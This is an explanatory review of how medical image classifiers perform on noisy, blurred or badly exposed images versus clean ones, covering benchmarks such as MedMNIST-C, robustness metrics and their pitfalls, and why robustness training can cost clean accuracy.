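# Robustness to image distortions and clean accuracy in medical image classifiers

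## What do clean accuracy and robustness mean for a diagnostic model?

Medical image classifiers are programs that assign a diagnosis, or another label such as tissue type, to an X-ray, scan, skin photograph or microscope image. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Developers usually test them on images much like the training examples, but clinics also produce images that are noisy, blurred, badly exposed or from a different scanner. A classifier that does well in testing can do much worse on these images. Robustness is the ability to keep giving correct answers on them. Several training methods can improve robustness, but they sometimes reduce clean accuracy, which is accuracy on good images.

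In *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025) trained three common network designs on X-rays from a large public collection, then added simulated noise to the test images only. One task was to tell pneumothorax (air outside the lung, which makes it collapse) from atelectasis (lung tissue that has lost its air). On the original images, the networks averaged an AUC of 0.737. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Under the strongest quantum noise, the grain that appears when too few X-ray photons reach the detector, the average fell to 0.382, which means that on average the networks ranked most pairs in the wrong order. This was an extreme stress test, with about 10 photons per pixel compared with about 1,000 in a realistic low-dose X-ray.

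### Clean images, shifts and corruptions

Standard training minimises average error on the training images as they are, with no defence added. Jiu and colleagues trained the networks in this experiment in nearly this way, though they flipped some images and rotated them by up to 10 degrees. They added no noise. The score of 0.737 is for clean accuracy, which is performance on test images without added distortion, from the same source as the training images.

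A distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. It can come from a new hospital, an older group of patients or a dirty lens. A corruption is a much narrower category. It is a defined image distortion, such as noise, blur or a contrast change, that leaves the correct diagnosis unchanged. Very severe noise may not meet that last condition. If a radiologist couldn't read the image either, the model's failure is weak evidence about how it should have been trained.

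Severity is the strength of a corruption, usually graded from 1 to 5. Jiu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10 defined by photon count, with each pixel receiving 1,000/*s*² photons at severity *s*. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the photon count, so doubling *s* halves the ratio. Most benchmarks choose their grades by hand, so a blur of severity 3 and a brightness change of severity 3 may not be equally hard.

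The standard way of turning all this into a measurement comes from everyday photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of distorted test photographs that later medical benchmarks copied in outline. They wrote ordinary accuracy as

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(x)=y),$$

the probability that classifier *f* gives the correct label *y* for an image *x* from the distribution *D* that also supplied the training images. Corruption robustness applies a distortion *c* to the image first and averages over a set *C* of distortions:

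$$E_{c\sim C}\,\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

Adversarial robustness, a separate and more heavily studied property, is accuracy under the most damaging small change an attacker could devise for a particular classifier, rather than average accuracy across distortions. The average fits image-quality problems better because the distortions from a failing detector aren't chosen to fool the classifier. Under the formula, common distortions should count more than rare ones, but benchmarks usually count every corruption equally, however rarely a given clinic would encounter it.

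"Robustness" is also used more broadly. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, found eight distinct meanings in 274 studies, including resistance to wrong labels, missing data and changes of hospital or patient group. Two published models can therefore both be called "robust" for different properties.

### Three defences

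Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. The copies keep their original labels, except in mixing methods, which blend the labels. Targeted augmentation imitates distortions known to occur in a given imaging method, such as photon noise in X-rays. Generic augmentation is not tailored to the imaging method. For example, RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as contrast or sharpness changes, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and MixUp overlays two whole images. Gong (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Accuracy-Robustness Trade-offs in Modern Image Data Augmentation Methods*, gives the MixUp rule as $\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$. The two labels are blended with the same weights, so a mix of 70% benign and 30% malignant images is labeled 70% benign and 30% malignant. The dose of augmentation is the share of training images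 that are altered and how strongly they are altered.

Resampling changes how often each image is used in training, and can leave some out, but doesn't alter the images themselves. If a skin dataset holds 900 benign lesions and 100 malignant ones, drawing each malignant image nine times as often gives the two classes equal weight. In imaging, "resampling" can also mean recomputing an image on a grid of a different size. Jiu and colleagues use it in this sense when they report that they "resampled" a set of X-rays to 512 × 512 pixels. This kind of resizing is routine preparation and is unrelated to resampling as a defence.

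Combined training uses two or more defences in one training run, or adds a loss on altered images to the loss on clean ones. (The loss is the number that training tries to minimise.) AugMix, a well-known example, sends an image through several random chains of alterations and mixes the results with the original. Developers often pair it with a loss term that penalises the network for giving different predictions on the original and the altered copies.

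Researchers have studied some of these approaches far more than others. Balendran and colleagues sorted the studies they reviewed into 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and kind of robustness. Of these, 142 dealt with distorted or altered inputs and only 15 with imbalanced data, the usual reason for resampling.

### How MedMNIST-C is built

A fair comparison of defences needs a fixed set of distorted medical images. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) provides one that covers 12 datasets and 9 imaging methods. Its images come from the MedMNIST collection, which Yang, Shi and colleagues assembled from public sources and shrank to 28 × 28 pixels (*MedMNIST v2*, 2021). The 2D datasets in MedMNIST range from 780 breast ultrasound images to 236,386 images of kidney cells. *MedMNIST-C* uses a later release at 224 × 224 pixels, which makes fine detail, and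 damage to it, easier to see.

They kept the training images clean and distorted the test images with five families of corruptions: digital, noise, blur, colour and intensity, and corruptions specific to one imaging method or task. They applied the two digital corruptions, JPEG compression and pixelation, to every dataset. They chose the rest by reviewing the literature on each imaging method for artefacts that occur with it.

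| Images | Noise | Blur | Colour and intensity | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology slides | none | defocus, motion | brightness up and down, contrast up and down, saturation | stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Chest X-rays | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | brightness up and down, contrast up and down | gamma correction up and down |
| Skin lesions | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | defocus, motion, zoom | brightness up and down, contrast up and down | black corners, overlaid characters |
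| Breast ultrasound | speckle | motion | brightness up and down, contrast down | none |

The corruptions chosen for each image type depend on how the image is made. Ultrasound waves scatter in tissue and produce speckle. A dermatoscope, the magnifier that dermatologists hold against the skin, can leave black corners in the frame. Slides collect stain and trap air. The number of corruptions therefore ranges from 6 for retinal OCT (cross-sections of the retina made with light) to 15 for skin lesions, counting brighter and darker separately. Each corruption has five severities, so every skin image in the test set has 75 distorted versions.

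Other descriptions of the benchmark do not always match this. *BioFuse*, a paper on combining features from several pretrained medical models, lists eleven corruptions for every dataset, but only the pathology and blood cell datasets have that many. The University of Bamberg's dataset page, *MedMNIST-C*, lists gamma correction as a colour corruption, while the original paper classes it as task-specific. This difference affects comparisons of averages for a whole family of corruptions.

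MedMNIST-C tailors its distortions to the type of image, but MediMeta-C, which *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses, has the same list of seven corruptions for images as different as mammograms and blood cells. A common list makes datasets easier to compare, but a tailored one is closer to what a particular clinic would see. Both benchmarks simulate their distortions, and MedMNIST-C applies them one at a time, whereas a real image can be dark, noisy and slightly out of focus all at once.

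Two features of MedMNIST-C affect how to read results from it. First, clean accuracy on its pathology dataset doesn't fit the usual definition. Yang and colleagues took the 7,180 test images from a different clinical centre than the training images, so even the "clean" score includes the effect of a change of hospital. Second, according to PyPI's *MedMNIST-C* page, the list of corruptions used to generate the test images can also supply targeted augmentation for training. The augmentation picks one corruption at random, or none, and draws its strength from the range between severity 1 and severity 5; for brightness that might be a factor between 1.1 and 1.9. A model trained this way has already seen the kinds of corruption it is tested on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged this on ImageNet-C and asked anyone who did it to say so. Di Salvo and colleagues also trained on some corruption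 families and tested on the others, which is a fairer measure of robustness to unforeseen distortions.

### Balanced accuracy, AUC and the two error scores

Plain accuracy is misleading when one class dominates. On a set of 950 harmless lesions and 50 melanomas, a classifier that labels every lesion harmless is 95% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, is 50%, because it is 100% accurate on harmless lesions and 0% accurate on melanomas. Balanced error is one minus balanced accuracy.

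AUC depends only on how a model ranks cases, not on the cut-off a clinic uses to call a case positive. This is a drawback when studying distortions, because if a darker exposure lowers all of a model's scores by the same amount, AUC stays the same but patients whose scores were just above the cut-off are now called negative. Even on clean images, a model can match another's AUC and have much lower accuracy. On retinal OCT, *BioFuse* matched the best earlier AUC of 0.992, but its accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.3% for the best earlier method.

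For comparing models, Di Salvo and colleagues adapted two scores from ImageNet-C. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the balanced error of model *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, and $E^f_{clean}$ for its balanced error on clean images. The balanced error score, BE, is

$$BE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

and the relative balanced error, rBE, is

$$rBE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{clean}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{AlexNet}_{s,c} - E^{AlexNet}_{clean}\right)}.$$

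Averaging over all corruptions gives one plain score and one relative score per dataset, normally as percentages. Lower is better. Both scores are divided by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to correct for some corruptions being harder than others, so AlexNet itself always scores 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline will do. They added the relative score because a model with a low clean error can still deteriorate badly on distorted images, and the plain score may hide this.

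The relative score can hide something as well. Take one corruption, with errors averaged over the five severities, and three models with invented figures:

| Model | Clean error | Corrupted error | Increase | BE | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 100% | 100% |
| A | 15% | 33% | 18 points | 82.5% | 90% |
| B | 25% | 37% | 12 points | 92.5% | 60% |

Model A has a BE of 33/40 and an rBE of 18/20, while model B has a BE of 37/40 and an rBE of 12/20. In every 1,000 patients, with equal numbers in each class, B gets 100 more wrong than A on clean images and 40 more wrong on corrupted ones, so no clinic has a reason to prefer it. B looks far more robust by rBE because it is less accurate on clean images and so has less accuracy to lose when images are corrupted.

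Something similar happens with real models. Di Salvo and colleagues found that VGG16, an older and very large network, had higher average balanced accuracy over the 12 datasets than AlexNet, both on clean images (80.5% against 78.7%) and on corrupted ones (65.9% against 62.9%). But its rBE was 114%, worse than AlexNet's, even though its accuracy dropped less on average (14.6 points against 15.8). This happens because rBE averages many separate ratios. When a corruption barely affects AlexNet, the denominator is close to zero, so even a modest drop in the other model's accuracy produces a very large ratio.

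The relative score (rBE) can turn negative when one of the two models does better on corrupted images than on clean ones. On a set of children's chest X-rays, *BioFuse* recorded an rBE of −621%, which would suggest very high robustness, but the BE was 209%, about twice AlexNet's error. This dataset lowers the paper's mean rBE from 283% to 207%. The relative score is easiest to trust when the models' clean scores are nearly equal. ViT-B, which uses the newer transformer design, had almost the same clean balanced accuracy as AlexNet (78.9%) and scored 72.0% on corrupted images, so its rBE of 60% reflects a real advantage.

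Clean accuracy is not a substitute for accuracy on distorted images either. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) compared two sizes of the same network on pathology images, measuring how often each stayed correct under random distortions. The larger one, ResNet-50, had the higher clean accuracy. On distorted images, it led by six points under defocus blur and half a point under motion blur, but trailed very slightly when the colours were oversaturated.

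Studies should report clean and corrupted scores together, in the same metric, for both the defended model and the same model after standard training. The difference between the two clean scores is the clean performance lost by using the defence instead of standard training. Published work often leaves out some of these scores. For example, when Di Salvo and colleagues compared augmentation methods, they reported AUC only on the corrupted test sets, so their results show what each method gained under distortion but not how much clean performance it lost.

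## Which distortions make diagnostic models fail, and how badly?

Di Salvo and colleagues released MedMNIST-C in 2024 with clean and corrupted scores for five networks, which make a useful baseline. They started each network from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, then trained it on each dataset's clean images. Four of the networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and build up from local patterns. The fifth, ViT-B, is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. The accuracies below are balanced accuracies, averaged over 12 datasets and three training runs. The last five columns give balanced error as a percentage of AlexNet's.

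| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Drop (points) | Digital | Noise | Blur | Colour | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 177 | 110 | 123 | 148 | 95 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 145 | 124 | 100 | 124 | 78 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 128 | 87 | 91 | 84 | 80 |
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 74 | 50 | 77 | 80 | 71 |

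With equal numbers of patients in each class, ResNet50's errors would rise from about 25 to 44 in every 100 patients, and ViT-B's from 21 to 28.

The family columns compare networks within each family of corruptions, so they can't be used to rank the families by harm. ResNet50's score of 177 for JPEG compression and pixelation means that it made far more errors than AlexNet on those images. Its score for noise was lower, at 110, but noise may have done as much harm, because AlexNet may also have done badly under it.

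ResNet50's poor result contradicts the pattern on ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect the cause is the size of the training sets, some of which have fewer than 1,000 images. They also used the same learning rate for all five networks, which may not have suited ResNet50, the least accurate of them on clean images as well.

### Noise, blur and exposure

Comparing one model's scores under several distortions is a better way to find out which do the most harm. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* describes a model that detects signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Changes in brightness and contrast moved its mean AUC by at most 0.012, while blur and strong JPEG compression lowered it by 0.03 to 0.07. Sensor noise did the most damage, lowering the mean AUC on one dataset to 0.539, which is close to guessing. The developers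 had left noise and blur out of training because both obscure microaneurysms, the smallest lesions the model must detect.

That reason also helps explain the ranking. A moderate brightness change shifts all pixels together and leaves edges and textures in place, whereas blur removes fine edges and noise adds false ones.

The stress test by Jiu and colleagues showed that chest X-ray models are also weak against noise at extreme strengths. In 2026, researchers trained three types of network to detect pneumonia on images from CheXpert, a large public collection. They then degraded the test images with Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, low contrast, underexposure, rotation, clipped anatomy and JPEG compression. Noise did the most harm overall. A vision transformer was the most robust, but its AUC on the degraded images averaged only 0.688. The researchers also trained versions of each network on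 enhanced images and on images with everything outside the lungs masked out. For all three types, training on the raw X-rays gave the highest AUC on clean validation images, but one of the processed versions was more robust.

Noise was again the most damaging distortion in *MedProbCLIP* (2026), which tested models on matching chest X-rays with their written reports rather than on diagnosis. Even mild noise made all of them perform much worse.

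Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, tested a network that detects breaks in the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb, on altered versions of the same 640 wrist X-rays. Gaussian blur reduced accuracy the most, and low resolution was also very damaging. Small errors in cropping the bone made little difference. Blur removes fine details such as thin fracture lines, but the strengths chosen for each distortion probably matter too. The strongest noise was faint, with a standard deviation of 6 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, while the strongest blur spread each point over several pixels of a 240-pixel image.

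Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, tried to make distortion strengths comparable by tuning each distortion until the altered image reached a set similarity to the original. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Severity 1 meant an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98 and severity 5 an SSIM of 0.50 to 0.59, though some distortions could not reach the top level. Even on this scale, the most harmful distortions varied by task. They were motion blur and Gaussian blur when models answered questions about an image, and compression and Gaussian noise when models had to locate something in it. In segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or lesion, 9 of the 15 most damaging distortions were specific to an imaging method, such as motion artefacts in retinal OCT, so a benchmark that used one list of distortions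 for all imaging methods would miss them.

Pathology is a partial exception to the rule that exposure matters less than blur. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that a network stays correct under random distortions of colon tissue slides:

| Distortion | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Brighter | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Defocus blur | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Darker | 76.8% | 77.0% |
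| Oversaturated colour | 77.0% | 76.9% |

ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean slides, and motion blur lowered that by about 50 points. But extra brightness reduced accuracy slightly more than defocus blur did. Overexposure can turn pale tissue pure white, and detail lost that way can't be recovered, unlike detail that is only dim.

### How accuracy falls as severity rises

An average over five severities does not show whether a model fails gradually or as soon as the image is slightly imperfect. Shehu, Flomo and colleagues (2026), in *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, reported accuracy at several severities on three MedMNIST-C datasets. These are the results for ResNet18, the largest network in their main comparison, averaged over four training runs:

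| Images | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 96.3% | 89.6% | 69.7% | 58.8% |
| Pathology slides | 90.6% | 85.8% | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Skin lesions | 77.0% | 75.8% | 72.7% | 68.4% |

The blood cell classifier lost nearly 7 points of accuracy at the mildest severity and more than 37 at the strongest. The skin classifier lost under 9 points, but this is weak evidence that it is robust, because 66.9% of the skin test images show ordinary moles. A program that called every lesion a mole would score 66.9%, only 1.5 points below ResNet18 at severity 5. The study's three smaller convolutional networks scored below 66.9%.

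Two details of the design probably make these results better than they would be in practice. Shehu and colleagues shrank the corrupted images to 28 × 28 pixels, which averages neighbouring pixels and so removes some of the noise. They also varied brightness, contrast and colour when training on pathology slides, so those networks had some protection against the colour corruptions.

### Have larger and newer models closed the gap?

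Size alone does not seem to make a model much more robust. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many parameters (adjustable weights) as ResNet-18, but on the pathology slides it was clearly better under only two of the five distortions, defocus blur and extra brightness. LiteMed-ViT, a transformer built by Shehu and colleagues, has about 1/48 as many parameters as ResNet-18. On blood cells it was slightly less accurate than ResNet-18 on clean images (95.1% against 96.3%) but more accurate on corrupted ones (75.6% against 72.5%).

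One possible reason is how the networks rescale their internal signals. ResNet18 uses averages recorded during training, which no longer fit when a distortion shifts the signals. The first layers of LiteMed-ViT compute new averages for each image. Shehu and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid this problem, but they did not separately test its effect on corrupted images. ResNet18 remained ahead of LiteMed-ViT on corrupted pathology slides (79.1% against 78.0%).

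Pretraining on non-medical images may matter more. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (Islam, Li and Glocker, 2023) compared convolutional networks with transformers on chest X-rays and skin lesions and found the transformers more robust. Training a vision transformer from scratch instead of from ImageNet weights removed much of its robustness. Its clean AUC for recognising X-rays with no abnormality hardly changed, staying at 0.86 to 0.88 across patient groups, so a test on undistorted images would not have revealed the difference.

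Vision-language models learn from very large numbers of images paired with text, so they should do well if broad pretraining is what helps. They can classify a scan without training on the task, by comparing it with a written description of each diagnosis. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) tested CLIP, a general model from OpenAI, and three medical versions of it (MedCLIP, BioMedCLIP and UniMedCLIP) under seven corruptions. Most had low accuracy even without corruption. On clean MedMNIST images of eight blood cell types, the four models scored between about 11% and 23%, where guessing would give 12.5%.

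Weak models like these can look very robust. On breast ultrasound, UniMedCLIP had the best corruption score of any model, with 73.08% accuracy on clean images and under each of the seven corruptions. It classified 114 of the 156 test scans correctly every time, almost certainly because it gave every scan the same label.

Imam and colleagues then fine-tuned BioMedCLIP on a tenth of the clean training images and called the result RobustMedCLIP. On a second blood cell dataset, this raised clean accuracy from 9% to 80% and average accuracy on corrupted images from 8% to 43%. RobustMedCLIP's accuracy was 37 points lower on corrupted images than on clean ones, a larger drop than the average for any network in the 2024 comparison. Under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, it scored 19%.

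A high share of retained clean performance can mislead in the same way. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, trained four compact models on only 50 images per class. ABMIL kept the largest share of its clean performance under corruption, 96%, but it was weak on most of the clean datasets. On corrupted blood cell images, its macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over classes) was 0.21, while TransMIL, another of the four, reached 0.60.

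A general-purpose chatbot that is more accurate than another on clean medical images can be less accurate on distorted ones. Cui and colleagues asked five models questions about medical images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0%, but distortion lowered its accuracy by 36.1 points, to about 31%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell about 6 points, from 50.0% to about 44%, and MedGemma, a medical model from Google, lost 3.1 points. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both general-purpose models, so these figures describe 2025 technology.

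The way developers adapt a large model also affects how well it handles distortion. Cui and colleagues taught MedGemma to locate structures in images using LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model succeeded on 65.4% of clean images and 22.3% of distorted ones. Locating structures in a poor image may be harder than answering questions about it, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. Their segmentation experiments are better evidence because they compared several ways of fine-tuning on the same task. Under distortion, overlap with the correct outline fell nearly twice as much with LoRA as with retraining all the weights (0.048 against 0.025 on a 0-to-1 scale).

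The gap is therefore smaller for pretrained transformers fine-tuned for a single task than for older convolutional networks, but it remains in newer and larger models.

### BioFuse and its negative score

*BioFuse* tests another hope, that several specialised models together will be sturdier than one. For each dataset it picks the best combination from nine pretrained medical models, joins their features end to end, and trains a decision-tree classifier on the result using clean images only. These are its results on MedMNIST-C, converted to percentages of AlexNet's scores, with the worst BE first:

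| Dataset | Clean balanced error | BE | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT, coronal | 14.1% | 335% | 629% |
| Abdominal CT, axial | 9.2% | 223% | 299% |
| Blood cells | 1.2% | 210% | 265% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 9.3% | 209% | −621% |
| Breast ultrasound | 20.4% | 159% | 324% |
| Kidney cells | 42.1% | 148% | 308% |
| Chest X-rays, 14 findings | 46.1% | 142% | 293% |
| Skin lesions | 37.6% | 130% | 302% |
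| Retinal OCT | 20.2% | 126% | 172% |
| Abdominal CT, sagittal | 27.2% | 126% | 207% |
| Retinal photographs | 50.5% | 107% | 243% |
| Pathology slides | 3.5% | 52% | 66% |
| **Mean** | | 164% | 207% |

AlexNet made fewer errors than BioFuse on the corrupted images of 11 of the 12 datasets. ViT-B's mean BE was 76%, less than half of BioFuse's. BioFuse's developers suspect that corruptions shift the features of the component models in different directions, which leads the classifier to make errors. They published corruption scores only for the combinations, so the cause could equally be the individual models, or the use of fixed features, whereas Di Salvo and colleagues retrained the whole network. Pathology was the one success, and several of the component models come from that field. Three of the five models in the pathology combination had been trained on at least 100 million patches of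 tissue slides.

The rBE of −621% for pneumonia means that one model's error fell while the other's rose. According to a footnote to the table, a negative value means that BioFuse's error increases less than AlexNet's, but under the formula that would give a ratio between 0% and 100%. The footnote also states that some artefacts make the signs of pneumonia easier to see.

The other figures in the row make AlexNet's improvement the likelier cause. BioFuse's clean error was 9.3%, and its error under corruption was about 2.1 times AlexNet's. If corruption had generally brought BioFuse's error below 9.3%, AlexNet's error on damaged images would have been below about 4.5%. That is hard to believe, because the best accuracy that *BioFuse* lists for any earlier method on the clean images is 96.1%, an error of 3.9%.

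A single corruption is enough to produce the figure. Suppose, as an invented example, that AlexNet's error falls from 12% to 11.9% under one corruption while BioFuse's rises from 9.3% to 20%. The ratio of the two changes is 10.7 divided by −0.1, or −10,700%. MedMNIST-C has 13 corruptions for this dataset, and if the other 12 have an unremarkable rBE of 219%, the mean is −621%. A trivial improvement in AlexNet can therefore make a failing model look extraordinarily robust, though only the errors for each corruption could show whether that happened here.

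### Changing one property at a time

Average accuracy across distortions can hide failures on specific ones. On the pneumonia X-rays in MedMNIST-C, MedCLIP was 80.1% accurate on clean images and averaged 53.4% on corrupted ones. A hospital whose images vary only in brightness could expect 78.7% accuracy, but one that stores pixelated copies could expect 37.9%.

Stress tests avoid this by changing one property of the image in steps while keeping everything else fixed. Islam and colleagues raised and lowered gamma (the balance between dark and mid-tones), contrast, brightness and sharpness, and added blur, each at six strengths. They tested four networks on 38,240 test X-rays from CheXpert and a further set from another hospital. AUC stayed fairly steady in most of the tests. But with a fixed cut-off for calling an X-ray positive, the share of sick patients detected and the share of healthy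 patients wrongly flagged rose or fell together.

Averaging can also hide this kind of failure. If brighter images raise scores and darker ones lower them, a hospital with brighter images gets more false alarms and one with darker images misses more disease, while the detection rate averaged over both barely changes. In the tests, the size of the shift also depended on the diagnosis and the network. Results also differed between patient groups and were worse for Black patients, who were under-represented in the data.

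One of the alterations Lin and colleagues tested on wrist X-rays caused a one-sided failure. CLAHE, a common technique that boosts local contrast to make an image easier to read, increased the network's false negatives, so it missed more fractures. Overall accuracy counts a missed fracture and a false alarm equally, although a patient sent home with an untreated break may be worse off than one called back for a second scan.

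Few studies give enough detail to detect such patterns. According to *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*, many heart ultrasound studies report strong results on images like the training data but do not show how accuracy falls as each artefact gets worse. Without that information, a clinic can't tell at what image quality it should stop relying on the model.

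## Why might robustness cost clean accuracy?

Training can make a model less sensitive to distortion, but in many experiments the more robust model is less accurate on clean images. The main explanation is that some image features predict the diagnosis well but are lost when the image is distorted. A model that learns to ignore these features does better on distorted images but worse on clean ones. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable or caused by flaws in current training methods.

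### A model with two features

Suppose a model has to tell benign lesions from malignant ones, which are equally common. It can use two features whose errors are independent. Fine texture gives the right answer on 95% of clean images but only 50% of noisy ones, which is no better than guessing. Coarse shape gives the right answer on 85% of both. When the two features disagree, the model's best option is to follow the more reliable one.

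If the model can't tell noisy images from clean ones, it needs a single rule for both. When a share *q* of the images is noisy, the accuracy of texture is

$$0.95(1-q) + 0.50q = 0.95 - 0.45q,$$

while the accuracy of shape stays at 0.85. Shape is the better choice once *q* exceeds 0.10/0.45 (or 10/45), about 22%. A model that switches gains 35 points on noisy images and loses 10 on clean ones.

| Rule | Clean | Noisy | Overall, 5% noisy | Overall, 50% noisy |
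|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use texture | 95% | 50% | 92.8% | 72.5% |
| Always use shape | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Texture if clean, shape if noisy | 95% | 85% | 94.5% | 90% |

The model learns its rule from the mix of clean and noisy images in training, which may not match the mix in the clinic. If developers add noise to half the training images but only 5% of the clinic's images are noisy, the model will rely on shape and classify 85% of the clinic's images correctly, whereas relying on texture would have classified nearly 93% correctly.

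If the model can tell noisy images from clean ones, it can score 95% on clean images and 85% on noisy ones, and the trade-off disappears. Even if it confused the two for one image in ten, it would still score 94% on clean images and 81.5% on noisy ones. Strong noise should be easy to recognise because it shows up in parts of the image that are normally smooth. Slight blur may be harder to recognise because some lesions naturally have soft edges.

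Real networks combine many features, so they are likely to shift gradually rather than switch at a threshold. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training on a mix of clean photographs and adversarially altered ones. Doubling the weight on clean photographs raised a ResNet18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 92.1% to 92.8%.

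### Worst-case changes and random ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a trade-off can be unavoidable even with unlimited data. Their artificial task has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the label, for example, 95% of the time. Many weak features each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly on the label's side of zero.

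If 10,000 weak features are each centred 0.03 from zero, any one of them gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is centred three standard deviations from zero on the correct side and gives the right label 99.9% of the time. A model trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the average.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can push all the weak features towards the wrong label, moving their centre from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features is then right only 0.1% of the time, while the strong feature barely changes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this task any classifier with a clean error of at most *δ* has an accuracy under attack of at most 19*δ*. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can't exceed 19% under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can't exceed 76%. Using only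 the strong feature gives 95% accuracy both on clean data and under attack.

This proof is about worst-case changes, and random noise has a very different effect. It pushes some weak features towards the right label and others towards the wrong one, so most of it cancels out in the average. Even with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times the adversary's largest change, the average would still give the right label 98% of the time. Blur or underexposure may shift many features together, which doesn't cancel, but neither is chosen to fool a particular model. The trade-off proved for attacks may therefore be smaller or absent for corruptions. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, also note that training for robustness to either attacks or corruptions brings only limited or selective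 gains in the other.

### Nonrobust features in medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical images contain features like the weak ones in this proof. They call a feature nonrobust if a tiny adversarial change can make it indicate a different class. They used five MedMNIST datasets: pathology slides, retinal OCT, pneumonia X-rays, abdominal CT and breast ultrasound.

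They trained a network on each dataset. Then they altered each training image that the network classified correctly, changing every pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They relabelled the image with that class. To a specialist, these images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled, so the only useful link between image and label was in the nonrobust features. A new network trained on the altered pathology images still reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2% on the original test images, where guessing would give 11%. A network trained the same way on pneumonia X-rays reached 81.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

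For the opposite test, they used adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case altered images so that it learns to ignore nonrobust features. Their version, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It treats error under attack as the sum of clean error and boundary error, which comes from images that the model classifies correctly but that a small change could push into another class. The loss is

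$$\ell\big(y, f(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta^*)\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on the clean image *x*. The second penalises different predictions on *x* and on its worst-case altered copy, $x+\delta^*$. A larger *β* puts more weight on consistency; Mouton and colleagues set it to 5. They then compared the networks on clean images and on MedMNIST-C. These are the balanced accuracies for two datasets:

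| Images | Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology slides | standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Pathology slides | adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal OCT | standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal OCT | adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points on every dataset except the pneumonia X-rays.

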